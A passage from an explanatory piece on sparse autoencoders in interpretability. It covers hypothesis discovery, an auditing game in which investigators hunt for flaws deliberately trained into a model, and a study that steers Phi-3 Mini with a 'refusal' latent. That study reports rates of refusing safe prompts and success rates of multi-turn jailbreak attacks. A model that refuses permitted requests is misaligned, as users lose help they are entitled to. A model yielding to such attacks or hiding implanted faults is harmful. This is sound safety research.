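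Their main example is research by Movva and colleagues, which looked for concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline:

1. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts.
2. They selected the latents that best predicted engagement.
3. A language model described those latents, and each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers.

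This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting or a version without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Movva is also a lead author of the position paper, so that paper's main evidence comes partly from its own authors.

The procedure doesn't require steering, and it can tolerate an unreliable latent. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests is too unreliable to use as a detector, but it can still lead researchers to the right hypothesis, that protests matter. They can then test the hypothesis without the latent by labeling headlines for protests directly.

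The final test needs new headlines, because in a dictionary of 10,000 latents with no relation to engagement, about 500 would pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance. New data will expose these false positives, but it can't recover a concept for which the SAE has no latent, so a failed search is weak evidence that no concept in the headlines predicts engagement.

Explaining a model's output requires intervening on the model as well as describing its latents. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited by Peng and colleagues, studied how a model writes rhyming couplets, using a method closely related to SAEs. After the model wrote a first line ending in "grab it", and before it began the second, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. The second line ended in "rabbit". The latents' descriptions suggested that the model had settled on a rhyme early, and experiments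 that intervened on the model supported this. Without those experiments, the active latents could have been a side effect with no role in choosing the word.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge the view that acting on known concepts matters more than discovering new ones. Members of the Google DeepMind team doubt that SAEs are the best tool even for discovery. They compare SAEs with other unsupervised methods, such as clustering, and say it is unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than techniques that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training.

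The same doubt applies to auditing models for faults. Marks and colleagues tested this in an auditing game, where investigators look for a flaw that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. SAE-based techniques seemed especially effective at first, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. An auditor who has that data can therefore search it first, and should confirm any fault that a latent suggests by testing the model's behaviour directly.

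Marks thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding unanticipated problems. He sees more value in cases where no data can separate good behaviour from bad. For example, a model that outputs what it represents as true and one that outputs what its user believes will give the same answers whenever the user is right. If users are the only source of labels, a probe can't learn the difference, but a latent with a known meaning might reveal it.

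### Checking one latent before use

A published refusal latent illustrates the tests to run before relying on a latent. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which left fewer than 100 candidates. They then clamped candidates to 12 on 250 prompts from the Wild Guard safety benchmark and chose the latent that increased refusals most consistently.

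Someone who wants to use the "refusal" latent to detect refusals would need to test it on new text first, though someone who only wants to steer could skip this. The latent's name is based on one refusal and on the latent's effects, and O'Brien and colleagues report no wider test of where it fires. The test would include refusals in different wordings and languages, since the "living room" latent failed on a language its description didn't mention. It would also include near misses, such as someone turning down an invitation, or a helpful answer about a dangerous chemical. With 100 refusals, a detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

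**It helps to measure an edit's effect on varied prompts.** The table compares the edited model with the original and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates are from Wild Guard. The multi-turn attacks are meant to lead the model toward a harmful answer over several messages, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Measure | Original | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
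|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with the latent clearly made the model refuse more prompts in general, but it did not make the refusals more selective. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points in the original model, 50 with the latent set to 10, and 28 with it set to 12. The effect also varied by topic. At 10, the success rate of attacks seeking malware fell from 80% to 41%, but for one of the five topics it rose slightly, from 24% to 28%.

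A similar edit to Llama 3.1 8B was more selective. It raised refusals from 59.8% to 80.0% on unsafe prompts and from 3.1% to 11.9% on safe ones, widening the gap from 57 points to 68, but it still lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%. A result for a latent in one model is therefore a poor predictor of the result for a latent with the same name in another.

When clamping a refusal latent increases refusals, some of the increase could come simply from disturbing the model. A researcher could test this by clamping randomly chosen working latents to the same value and checking whether any of them increases refusals as much, using prompts that played no part in choosing the refusal latent. O'Brien and colleagues clamped several other latents that were active during the refusal and found no such effect, which is evidence that the effect is specific to the refusal latent.

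**Steering can reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks.** MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. With the refusal latent set to 12, the model kept only about a quarter of its lead over guessing, and it chose option C far more often than any other. It never refused a benchmark question, so excessive caution doesn't explain the loss. Poor reconstruction by the SAE doesn't explain it either, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back. Steering with a philosophy latent reduced accuracy even more in some cases, so the damage seems to come from this kind of steering in general and not from refusal in particular.

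These results make the latent unsuitable for steering every prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier suspects a prompt is unsafe. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones, and steering affects flagged prompts the same way as other prompts. Setting the latent to 10 on flagged prompts only would make the model refuse about 87% of unsafe prompts and 8% of safe ones, without reducing accuracy on unflagged prompts. Refusing every flagged prompt outright would bring total refusals to 96% of unsafe prompts and 11% of safe ones, and would not require an SAE.
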